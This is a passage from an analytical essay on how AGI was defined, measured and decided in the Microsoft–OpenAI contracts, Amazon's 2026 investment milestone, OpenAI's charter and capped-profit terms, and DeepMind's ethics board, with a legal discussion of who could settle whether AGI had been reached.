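But the capability to earn money is much harder to measure than money already earned. Suppose OpenAI believed its system could do the work of 2 million office staff, at a profit of $10,000 a year for each. It would earn $20 billion a year and reach $100 billion in five years. Microsoft could reply that rivals would soon offer similar systems and push the profit down to $2,000, so that reaching $100 billion would take 25 years. Neither company could prove its forecast, so the right to approve the method mattered a great deal. Microsoft could insist on cautious assumptions about prices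 and competition, which would make it hard for the board to show that OpenAI had reached the threshold.

### How far the profit bar moved

The best-known figure for the threshold is $100 billion. The Information reported it in December 2024 from documents OpenAI had given to investors, and described it as the total profit due to the earliest investors, including Microsoft. Two more figures came out later at the trial. In January 2023 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, sent his board a memo with a target return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, put the amount OpenAI needed to repay all its investors at $275 billion.

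These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different investors. The $92 billion was Microsoft's share, the $275 billion was for all investors, and the $100 billion was for only the earliest ones. But a threshold defined as "the maximum profits investors are entitled to" could be any of the three, depending on which investors the contract meant.

Under the terms in the memo, the target would also grow with inflation and, from 2025, by an additional 20 per cent a year until OpenAI met it. The table leaves out inflation and assumes that the first increase came in 2025, that OpenAI paid nothing in the meantime, and, for the last column, that the other investors' claims grew at the same rate.

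| Year | Microsoft's target | All investors' targets |
|---|---|---|
| Before the increases | $92 billion | $275 billion |
| 2025 | $110 billion | $330 billion |
| 2026 | $132 billion | $396 billion |
| 2027 | $159 billion | $475 billion |
| 2028 | $191 billion | $570 billion |

Four 20% increases multiply the target by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, told the court that the sum would more than double in less than four years. Nadella answered that the figure could have been 92, zero or negative, because Microsoft had taken the risk when nobody else would.

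If payments counted towards the target, as one would expect, OpenAI would have had to pay Microsoft a fifth of the outstanding amount every year to stop it growing. On $92 billion, that is $18.4 billion a year. OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. By then, after five increases, the target would have been about $229 billion, and stopping its growth would have taken almost $46 billion a year.

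A threshold that rises by a fifth each year is a poor measure of technology, because a system that exactly met it in 2025 would have fallen well short in 2028 without getting any worse. The rising threshold suited Microsoft, though, because each year of delay prolonged its exclusive rights and added to what it was owed.

### One declaration or two

Press accounts disagree on how the 2019 and 2023 thresholds fitted together. The Information reported in December 2024 that under the 2023 agreement AGI "would be achieved only when" OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits. On that account, there was a single test, because the profit requirement was part of the definition of AGI. OpenAI could have cut Microsoft off with a single declaration, but only after meeting the profit requirement.

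By mid-2025 the same outlet was describing two clauses. According to The Decoder's summary, the original clause still let the board declare AGI in the charter's sense and end Microsoft's access. The added clause covered "sufficient AGI", which required a separate determination by the board and would end Microsoft's *exclusive* rights. It also included a separate safeguard for Microsoft.

According to two accounts, Microsoft would also have kept its access even if OpenAI reached AGI. A source told The Information in 2024 that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not. At the trial, Molo said the 2023 agreement had widened Microsoft's access to include AGI. If so, a declaration of AGI alone would have changed much less, and Microsoft's main risk would have been losing its exclusivity at the second threshold.

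If the profit test was part of the definition of AGI, Microsoft's approval of the method protected the company completely, and OpenAI's board could do little by itself. If the two tests were separate, the board could ignore the profits and use the older, vaguer test, over which Microsoft had no say.

The companies signed the 2019 exhibit four years before they added the term "sufficient AGI", so only the text of the 2023 agreement could settle this. The account with two separate tests is more likely, because it is later and more detailed and fits how both companies behaved in 2025. Microsoft is unlikely to have fought so hard to remove a clause that OpenAI could use only with Microsoft's approval. The reports of guaranteed access may describe the ordinary licence, which ran to 2030, and leave out the exception, but this is a guess, and Molo's description counts against it.

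### The clause as bargaining power

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to restructure its commercial arm so that it could eventually sell shares to the public, but it needed Microsoft's consent. It also wanted to reduce the 20 per cent of its revenue that it paid to Microsoft. Microsoft wanted the AGI clause removed and its rights to OpenAI's intellectual property extended beyond 2030. OpenAI refused to give up the clause.

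Altman suggested publicly that AGI was within sight, while Nadella dismissed such talk as hype. Nadella's company nevertheless wanted the clause removed, which is surprising because someone who thinks AGI is far away should not mind a clause that takes effect when it arrives.

This makes sense because the clause depended on a *declaration* of AGI. Suppose Microsoft's rights up to 2030 were worth $50 billion. If Microsoft saw a 2% chance that OpenAI's board would make a declaration that held up in court, the clause's expected cost was $1 billion. At 20%, it was $10 billion. Nadella could be certain that no real AGI was coming and still put the chance at 20%, since the definition was loose and the people applying it worked for OpenAI. Even a declaration that later failed in court could have disrupted Microsoft's products during the case.

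The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder, that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. Microsoft could therefore have lost OpenAI's best technology when AGI was declared, without having been free to build a replacement. It was already having trouble learning how OpenAI's models worked. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired to lead its own AI work, reportedly complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its obligations to share information.

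OpenAI's position had weaknesses too. Declaring AGI would have started a fight with Microsoft, its largest investor, while OpenAI still needed Microsoft's signature. Microsoft could have stalled the talks, which would have wrecked OpenAI's plan to sell shares but preserved Microsoft's claim on revenue and future profits. Threatening to declare AGI was therefore probably more useful to OpenAI than declaring it.

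The idea of declaring AGI on the strength of a coding agent, which press reports raised in June 2025, was part of these negotiations. So was the dispute over "Five Levels", OpenAI's unpublished paper on stages of AI ability. Press reports claimed that OpenAI had held the paper back partly because of the Microsoft contract, which OpenAI denied. The claim is plausible because, if OpenAI had published a scale and placed its current models low on it, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted the scale against any early declaration of AGI. But companies shelve papers for many reasons, and this incentive doesn't prove that OpenAI acted on it.

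One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. This would have helped Microsoft by pushing the threshold further into the future. The threshold would still have been vague, because ASI has no agreed test either.

In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. He was right if he meant in science or product planning, but it was one of the most useful terms OpenAI had in its negotiations with Microsoft.

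### The October 2025 terms

Microsoft and OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding in a joint statement on 11 September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). The binding agreement followed on 28 October, and *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) set out its terms.

OpenAI got its restructuring, and Microsoft received a 27 per cent stake valued at about $135 billion. Nolan (2025) judged that Microsoft gained this large stake while keeping most of what it had valued in the partnership. The stake replaced the old profit-sharing arrangement. That probably also ended the profit test, since a shareholder's profit has no cap for a threshold to refer to, although the announcement did not mention sufficient AGI.

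The largest change for Microsoft was that AGI could no longer end its access to the technology it sold. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models from after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI's consumer hardware was excluded. Several other rights still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's rights were exclusive, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was the only one offering OpenAI's models through an API (the connection by which other companies' software uses a model), until AGI.
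- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research lasted until an expert panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Research meant the confidential methods for developing models, including models that OpenAI kept for internal use. Microsoft kept its rights to the architecture, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the code for running and fine-tuning models, whatever happened.
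- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, with the payments spread over a longer period.

Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, limits based on the computation used in training. OpenAI gave no number but described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train leading models in 2025.

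The other important change was that an independent panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI, which had the most to gain, therefore no longer had the final word. Deciding whether AGI had arrived was no easier, and The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticized the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant. When Altman and Nadella appeared together on a podcast, they still had no shared definition or timeline.

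Suppose OpenAI had declared AGI in January 2027 and the panel had verified it that September. Microsoft would have lost its share of revenue in September, along with its research rights, which would have ended more than three years early. It would have kept its rights to the models and products until the end of 2032, but probably not the exclusivity. The limit on Microsoft's own models applied only "prior to AGI being declared", so it would have lapsed in January. The announcement tied some rights to the declaration, some to the verification and some simply to "AGI", so the companies would have needed the full contract to know which rights applied during the eight months in between.

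The research rights would have expired after 2030 even if the panel had never verified AGI, but the revenue share had no end date. *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* (Field, 2026) describes the payments under these terms as continuing in perpetuity. OpenAI could therefore stop paying Microsoft a fifth of its revenue only by persuading the panel that it had built AGI.

Around the same time, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a target that did not mention AGI. They wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came, instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The new target was as vague as the old one, but no payments to Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI met it.

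### The end of the clause

The October terms lasted six months. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, whose cloud business competes with Microsoft's. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that nothing had changed between them. They said that Microsoft still had its exclusive licence and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same", but they did not include the definition.

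Two months later the companies replaced the agreement. OpenAI (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and subject to a total cap. Microsoft would stop paying a revenue share to OpenAI. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear first on Azure.

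The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as ending the clause. Field reaches the same conclusion and adds that the expert panel is gone too. OpenAI may therefore never have to announce that it has reached AGI. The table compares the three sets of terms, using press accounts for the first.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
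| Who decides whether AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board; Microsoft approves the method for the profit test | OpenAI declares, panel verifies | Nobody |
| Models and products | Licence to 2030, which a declaration could end | To 2032, including after AGI | To 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Until AGI or sufficient AGI | Until AGI | Ended |
| Revenue share paid to Microsoft | 20 per cent | Until panel verifies AGI | To 2030, with a cap |
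| Microsoft's own AGI work | Barred until 2030 | Allowed, with compute limits if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not in the announcement |

The companies said they wanted flexibility, certainty and a simpler partnership. They did not explain why they removed AGI in particular, but the terms suggest why both might have wanted to.

OpenAI had more to gain from freedom to work with other cloud providers than from a clause it might never manage to use, because many business customers already kept their data with Amazon or Google. Field links this new freedom to OpenAI's pursuit of those customers and its reported plans to go public. The prospect of going public also gave OpenAI a reason to make its costs predictable. Investors can estimate the effect of a 20 per cent payment that ends in 2030, but can hardly estimate one that ends when unnamed experts recognise AGI.

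Suppose the payments stayed at their expected 2026 level of roughly $7 billion a year, which they won't, and there were no cap. If a panel would have verified AGI at the end of 2028, the April terms cost OpenAI two extra years of payments, or $14 billion. If the panel would have done so only at the end of 2035, the new terms save OpenAI five years of payments, or $35 billion. The break-even date is the end of 2030. By accepting that date, OpenAI gave up the benefit of an early declaration in exchange for protection against a late one. This suggests that it did not expect to convince a panel much before then, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI was also bargaining for the freedom to use other clouds.

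Microsoft lost its exclusive licence and a revenue share that might have gone on for decades. In return, it got payments that no declaration of AGI could interrupt, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The Next Web argues that Microsoft gave up exclusivity because it no longer needed it, and points to three AI models the company had built itself. That was probably part of the reason, but the article goes too far in claiming that no other explanation makes sense. Exclusivity was due to end at AGI anyway, and Microsoft remained a major shareholder, so its stake would offset some of its lost sales if OpenAI sold more through Amazon and Google.

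### After the clause

Brockman told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that no contractual trigger depended on AGI any more, which was correct under the April agreement.

Under the October 2025 terms, his welcome to the "AGI era" would not have been enough to change anything either, because OpenAI would have had to declare AGI and the panel would have had to verify it. But the remark could later have served as evidence that OpenAI believed it had reached AGI or, if no declaration followed, that the company used the term loosely.

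Altman's dismissal of the term a few days before the launch would have been awkward in the opposite way, because a company that expects to ask a panel to verify AGI doesn't want its chief executive on record calling the term irrelevant. By September neither man had to be careful, because OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, unless the payments reach the cap first, and Microsoft has its licence through 2032, whether or not anyone thinks AGI has arrived.

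## Which other company commitments have depended on AGI?

Two months before OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from their contract, OpenAI signed an agreement with Amazon under which the due date for $35 billion may have depended on AGI. OpenAI had also tied a promise in its charter and its terms for investors to AGI, and DeepMind reportedly obtained a commitment about AGI when Google bought it.

### Amazon's $35 billion

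On 27 February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, Amazon would buy $15 billion of shares on 31 March. It would have to buy the other $35 billion when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares on a US stock market, whichever came first. This obligation would end on 31 December 2028, or sooner if the companies ended their partnership on cloud services and products.

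Amazon filed the contract too, but in the public copy of Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026) it redacted the definition of the milestone, which the contract calls a "Mandatory Funding Event". The rest of the text shows how the trigger was meant to work:

1. The event happens.
2. OpenAI tells Amazon in writing within two business days. A late notice delays the payment by the same number of days but doesn't cancel it.
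3. Five business days after receiving the notice, Amazon buys all the remaining shares, provided that certain other conditions hold. Amazon redacted some of these as well.

The public copy does not mention an expert panel, though the hidden definition might. Because about a week is very little time to assess whether a system is AGI, the event was probably easy to check or already included a finding by a named person or body. If the companies disagreed, a Delaware court would decide without a jury.

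The claim that the milestone was AGI comes from The Information, which published it two days before the signing. Three unnamed people who had communicated with OpenAI executives told it that the $35 billion could hinge on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public. According to Sharma, in *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, the terms were still under negotiation and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The three people were right about both amounts and the stock-market condition, which makes the rest of their account more credible. But the negotiators could have changed the milestone in the last two days, or given "AGI" a private meaning, as OpenAI and Microsoft had done with their profit test.

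Amazon said in its press release that it expected to invest the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". This timing suggests Amazon was not counting on AGI in the ordinary sense, since few investors would expect a machine that outperforms people at most paid work to arrive within months. It may instead have been counting on a stock-market listing, a much easier milestone, or its own right to buy early.

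Altman appeared to deny the story on the day of the signing, when he told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a signal that the hidden milestone was not AGI. Altman may have meant that OpenAI no longer wanted AGI in any of its contracts, but he mentioned only deals that stop at AGI, as some of Microsoft's rights would have. Under Amazon's reported condition, AGI would instead trigger a payment, so his statement could be true even if the contract included that condition.

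The milestone also mattered less than the size of the payment suggests, because Amazon could buy any or all of the shares at any time before a listing, at a price fixed in February. If OpenAI's value rose, Amazon would want the shares anyway, and nobody would need to argue about the milestone. But if the shares had lost 40 per cent of their value, the milestone would have forced Amazon to pay $35 billion for shares worth $21 billion. Amazon could then have avoided a $14 billion loss by successfully disputing that OpenAI had met the milestone.

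Amazon paid the full amount within five months. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2026) cites Amazon's 31 July filing, which shows that the company paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. The Information reported the same day, according to PYMNTS, that OpenAI had not gone public and that Amazon had not said why it made the remaining investment.

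Amazon was free to buy early, so its payment is not evidence that OpenAI had reached AGI or any other milestone. The instalments suggest that Amazon chose to pay. If a Mandatory Funding Event had occurred in the spring, the contract would have required Amazon to buy everything at once, unless the law allowed only part of the purchase.

The Financial Times reported that neither condition had been met. Two articles summarizing its report describe the missing milestone differently. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, in Chinese, describes it as a major breakthrough in AI technology, while LiFO's *Amazon*, in Greek, describes it as the launch of an innovative product. Neither mentions AGI, but both are translated paraphrases and can't establish the contract's wording. The Chinese article adds that, according to people familiar with the matter, Amazon agreed to commit the full sum only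 after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which allowed Amazon's cloud business to serve OpenAI. If so, Amazon paid because its commercial position had improved, and OpenAI's technology had little to do with it.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter promised that the company would step aside if a careful project neared AGI "before we do", which would have been a far greater sacrifice than a payment. OpenAI made the promise because it was concerned that the last stage before AGI would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the clause as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

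The charter doesn't name a judge, so in practice OpenAI's own managers and directors would decide whether the other project has good values, takes safety seriously, is close to AGI and is ahead of OpenAI. They would have a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't meet these conditions.

The charter's example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", doesn't compare the rival's chances with OpenAI's. Suppose OpenAI's board gave a rival a 55 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI a 65 per cent chance. The rival would meet the example trigger, but OpenAI could say that the rival was not going to get there "before we do". If the board put OpenAI's chance at 40 per cent, the promise would apply. OpenAI would therefore never have to keep the promise if it always believed it was in the lead.

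Anthropic is the obvious candidate for such help today, since former OpenAI employees founded it with safety as its stated purpose. Anyone arguing that the promise now applies would have to show that Anthropic is close to AGI as the charter defines it and ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI could reply that it is ahead, or cite Altman's 2025 remark that "we built AGI", which if true would mean that nobody else could build it first.

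OpenAI no longer gives the promise much prominence. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the charter with the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 and found that the newer document doesn't mention stepping aside for another project. In it, OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This commitment is looser because it has no triggering condition and doesn't require OpenAI to give up anything to a rival.

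Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a reasonable prediction, but the charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, and leaving a promise out of a new document does not withdraw it. The difference may matter little in practice, because the charter is a public statement rather than a contract, so a rival probably could not sue to enforce it.

The two documents also differ on what makes AGI safe. Keeping the 2018 promise would reduce the number of competitors and leave the most advanced technology with one careful project. In 2026 Altman took the opposite view, quoted by Desmarais, that the only solution is to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring", an allusion to Tolkien's ring of power. Someone who holds that view has a principled reason to drop the promise as well as a commercial one. The charter also warned against concentrating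 power, but it did not explain how OpenAI would avoid this while helping a single project to win.

### Investors and the nonprofit

In 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit set up a commercial arm to raise money, and its investors accepted an unusual cap on their profits. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions the cap alongside the charter promise.

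The operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm also advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since they might lose all of it and it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. This warning disclosed a risk, which would have made it harder for investors to complain later that OpenAI had misled them. It made no right or payment depend on the arrival of AGI, so it didn't need a test for AGI.

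The cap did not formally depend on AGI either. Investors would reach it by earning a certain amount of money, however OpenAI made it. But OpenAI's founders expected that only something like AGI could produce enough profit to return a hundred times what investors put in.

The term that did depend on AGI governed control of the technology. A rule on OpenAI's website excluded AGI from the company's commercial licences once the nonprofit's board determined that it had arrived, and the limit on Microsoft's licence followed that rule. This worked only if the board could recognise AGI and was willing to act against the people who had paid for it.

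In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman announced that OpenAI would replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. He wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. The argument was convenient for OpenAI, which needed new investors, but it has some force. If one company captured most of the gains from AGI, a cap would stop its shareholders from owning much of the economy. But if ten companies compete, none may ever reach its cap, and a capped company will struggle to raise money against uncapped ones.

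When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and received about a quarter of the shares. It also received the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. That right depends on the share price, which is much easier to establish than the arrival of AGI.

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders tried to protect AGI from commercial interests several years before OpenAI did. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* described an agreement the founders had reached with Google when it bought their London laboratory in 2014. According to the magazine, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would give an Ethics Board, rather than Google, final control over any AGI that DeepMind built. The account relied on unnamed sources, and the companies had not disclosed who sat on the board.

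Later accounts suggest that the arrangement gave DeepMind little protection. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a safety council, created after the purchase with Musk as a member, that met only once. It may have been the same body. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that, after years of talks, Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure. The founders had argued that a single company should not control powerful AI. They would have had little need for this structure if an outside board already had a secure right to control AGI.

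The 2021 report covered the failed talks, not the 2014 agreement, whose current status is unclear. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, which made it harder to say which technology would count as DeepMind's own.

### The four parts compared

The table applies the four parts of a trigger to the commitments above, leaving out the warning to investors because it had no consequence.

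| Commitment | Definition | Evidence | Decider | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's second payment, 2026 | Redacted; reportedly AGI | Redacted | OpenAI gives notice; a Delaware court settles disputes | Amazon buys all remaining shares |
| Charter promise, 2018 | Charter's AGI, plus a suitable rival that is close to it | A forecast | Nobody named | OpenAI stops competing and helps the rival |
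| Nonprofit's hold on AGI, until 2025 | Charter's AGI | Not specified | The nonprofit's board | AGI falls outside commercial licences |
| DeepMind and Google, 2014 (reported) | AGI; wording unpublished | Unknown | Ethics Board, members undisclosed | The board controls the technology |

The Amazon contract was the easiest to enforce because each side could ask a court to order the other to perform, and each would have had a financial reason to do so. In the other three cases, the commitment was mostly meant to protect the general public, who had no contract and no seat on the board. The public depended on directors or founders being willing to act against the company's owners, and DeepMind's owner had already refused to give its founders the independence they would have needed.

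## Who can settle whether AGI has been reached?

In most of the commitments described so far, the company that made the promise would also have judged when it applied. Contracts can instead let one party's board decide in good faith, require the other party's consent, or give the question to an outside panel. Under any of these arrangements, a party that dislikes the decision can sue, so a court may end up deciding. Elon Musk went directly to court in 2024 and asked it to rule that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was AGI.

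### A board that decides in good faith

The 2019 contract left OpenAI's board to determine whether a system was AGI, so a judge would mostly have asked whether the directors had made that determination honestly. If the contract had instead ended Microsoft's licence "when OpenAI achieves AGI", a judge would have had to decide whether a particular system was AGI.

American law reads a duty of good faith into every contract. The Delaware Supreme Court considered how demanding the duty is in *DV Realty Advisors v. Policemen's Annuity* (2013). Investors in a property partnership could remove its manager if they determined "in good faith" that removal was necessary, and they did so after the manager repeatedly delivered accounts late. The court upheld the removal, holding that such a decision fails only if it goes so far beyond reasonable judgement that it seems "essentially inexplicable on any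 ground other than bad faith".

Under that standard, Microsoft would have had to prove that the directors didn't believe their own declaration, or that no sensible director could have made it. Showing that most AI researchers disagreed with the board would not have been enough. Minutes showing that the board had commissioned no tests would have helped Microsoft, as would an email linking the date of the declaration to a fundraising round. The loose definition would have helped OpenAI, since directors could sincerely adopt whichever reading of "most economically valuable work" their system satisfied. A contract requiring the determination to be reasonable as well as honest would have been harder for them to satisfy.

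Suing would also have been slow. Musk filed a federal suit in August 2024 and asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. She refused, calling such relief "extraordinary and rarely granted" in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court, Northern District of California). According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she thought the whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028, but offered an earlier trial on part of it. That part reached a jury in spring 2026, about 20 months after Musk filed.

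If Microsoft had spent 20 months challenging a declaration of AGI, OpenAI would have kept almost $12 billion in revenue share at the 2026 rate, and would have had to repay it only if it lost. But the delay could also have hurt OpenAI, because its models ran on Microsoft's servers and Microsoft could have kept selling them unless OpenAI won an emergency court order.

### Consent that a party cannot unreasonably refuse

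Microsoft had a say under the 2023 profit test because it had to approve the board's method. A party with an unlimited right of approval can refuse without giving a reason. Contracts often limit this right by saying that a party may not "unreasonably withhold" its consent.

Judges have worked out what counts as a reasonable refusal mostly in lease disputes. In *Kendall v. Ernest Pestana* (1985), a tenant at San Jose's airport wanted to transfer a lease, and the landlord demanded more rent in return for consenting. The California Supreme Court held that a landlord needs a commercially reasonable objection, such as doubt about whether the new tenant can pay, and that wanting more rent than the lease provides does not qualify. By the same reasoning, Microsoft could not have rejected a profit forecast merely because accepting it would end its exclusive rights, but it could have rejected a forecast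 that assumed no competitor would ever cut prices.

A right of consent changes which company has to sue. When OpenAI's board decides alone, the declaration takes effect and Microsoft must sue to undo it. When Microsoft must consent, nothing changes until it agrees, so OpenAI has to sue and bear the cost of the delay. OpenAI would usually also have to prove that the refusal was unreasonable. The requirement that consent not be unreasonably withheld still helps OpenAI somewhat, because Microsoft would have to give reasons, which OpenAI could attack with documents and expert evidence.

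A vague definition of AGI would favour whoever decides whether it has been reached. A board can honestly declare AGI under a loose definition, and a party asked to consent can reasonably object under a strict one.

### An outside panel

Under the October 2025 terms, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Under American contract law, such a panel can work in two main ways. In expert determination, a named specialist decides a defined factual question, as when an accountant works out how much cash a company held on the day it was sold. In arbitration, private judges decide a whole dispute in place of a court.

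| | Expert determination | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Facts in the expert's field that the contract specifies | Any dispute the contract covers, including what its terms mean |
| Procedure | Experts can investigate and use their own knowledge | Each side presents evidence and argument |
| Review by a court | Varies by state; typically for fraud, bad faith or straying beyond the question | Very narrow, for reasons such as corruption, bias or exceeding the arbitrator's powers |
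| Enforcement | The winner sues on the contract | A court can turn the award into a judgment |

An arbitrator's reading of a contract is usually final, even if it is wrong. In *Oxford Health Plans v. Sutter* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that an arbitrator's interpretation stands "however good, bad, or ugly", as long as the arbitrator was interpreting the contract. Experts have narrower authority. In *Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse* (2017), Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business and wanted an independent auditor to rule on a claim of more than $2 billion. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the auditor could decide only a narrow adjustment to the price.

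The choice between an arbitration panel and an expert panel matters because the AGI question mixes facts with interpretation. An expert can measure whether a system outperforms office workers, but whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages is a question about the contract. An arbitration panel could choose a reading and apply it, while an expert panel might have to wait for a court unless the contract gave it the power to choose.

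The October announcement called the panel "expert" but didn't explain which kind of authority it had. It also left out four practical matters:

- **Members.** The companies did not announce who would choose the panel or what would disqualify a candidate. Many people qualified to judge a leading AI model work for a company that builds one, own shares in one or have advised one.
- **Standard of proof.** Suppose each of five experts thought it 60 per cent likely that a system met the definition. All five would vote yes if the test was "more likely than not", and all five would vote no if it was "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard that American courts use for some claims.
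- **Evidence.** The panel might have had to judge a released product or a stronger model that OpenAI kept for internal use. It might have run its own tests or relied on OpenAI's, and Microsoft might or might not have been allowed to reply.
- **Timetable.** Each month of deliberation would have cost OpenAI nearly $600 million in revenue share at the 2026 rate, unless the contract backdated the result. Microsoft had no reason to hurry.

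The private contract may have dealt with all of this. The companies dropped the panel in April 2026, before anyone had used it.

### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million in its first years, sued the company on 29 February 2024. In his *Complaint* (2024), he accused OpenAI of breaking a "Founding Agreement" to develop AGI for humanity. He asked for a "judicial determination" that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence, and for the same ruling on Q*, a project still in development, and OpenAI's other next-generation language models.

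Musk's evidence that OpenAI had achieved AGI included a paper in which Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. This was embarrassing for Microsoft but weak support for Musk, since an incomplete version of something is usually not the thing itself. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* called the claim contentious "to say the least" and noted that OpenAI's charter leaves much room for interpretation.

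Musk also objected to OpenAI's board deciding the question. According to Freethink, he alleged that its new directors lacked AI expertise and were "ill-equipped by design" to judge independently whether AGI had arrived. He feared that a board under Microsoft's influence would fail to declare AGI and so keep the technology in Microsoft's hands. A year later, Microsoft was concerned that the board would declare AGI too soon. Both fears made sense, because the board's mission gave it a reason to declare AGI, while its dependence on Microsoft's investment gave it a reason not to.

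OpenAI dismissed the suit in court as "frivolous" and "incoherent", Fortune (2024) reported. In a memo to staff quoted in Axios' *Memos* (2024), its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that GPT-4 could solve "small tasks in many jobs", but that the ratio of human work to GPT-4's work in the economy was still "staggeringly high". He added that an AGI would be able to devise new solutions to longstanding challenges, which GPT-4 couldn't do.

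Kwon was probably right about GPT-4, but neither of his tests is in the charter. The first measures how much work people have handed over to a system, which depends on prices and habits as well as ability. The second requires original discoveries, which most paid work doesn't involve. When OpenAI (2025) answered Musk's later suit, it dropped "highly autonomous" and described AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. In a dispute over a declaration, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted all these versions to argue that OpenAI changed its definition to suit the occasion.

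*Musk names Microsoft as a defendant in amended OpenAI lawsuit* (Silicon Republic, 2024) recounts that Musk dropped his first suit in the summer of 2024, without getting the ruling he wanted, and soon filed another. The new complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024), first asked the court to declare the licence void. If the court found the licence valid, Musk wanted it to rule that GPT-4 and two later versions, GPT-4T and GPT-4o, were AGI and therefore fell outside it. He didn't add Microsoft as a defendant until November 2024. Before then, a ruling on the licence might not have bound Microsoft, because court judgments generally bind only the parties to a case.

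Musk's rights were uncertain too. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected his argument that a series of emails formed an express contract but let him argue that the parties' conduct implied one. The claims she considered for the first phase of the case concerned broken promises, fraud and misuse of charitable gifts, and none required her to decide whether a model was AGI. At trial, Musk acknowledged that he had no contract setting the terms of his donation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026).

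The trial, in Oakland in April and May 2026, centred on whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal duty to use gifts for the purpose donors intended. AGI came up constantly because it is part of OpenAI's mission, but the lawyers hardly discussed what it was. The Information reported that Gonzalez Rogers reassured the jury that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail.

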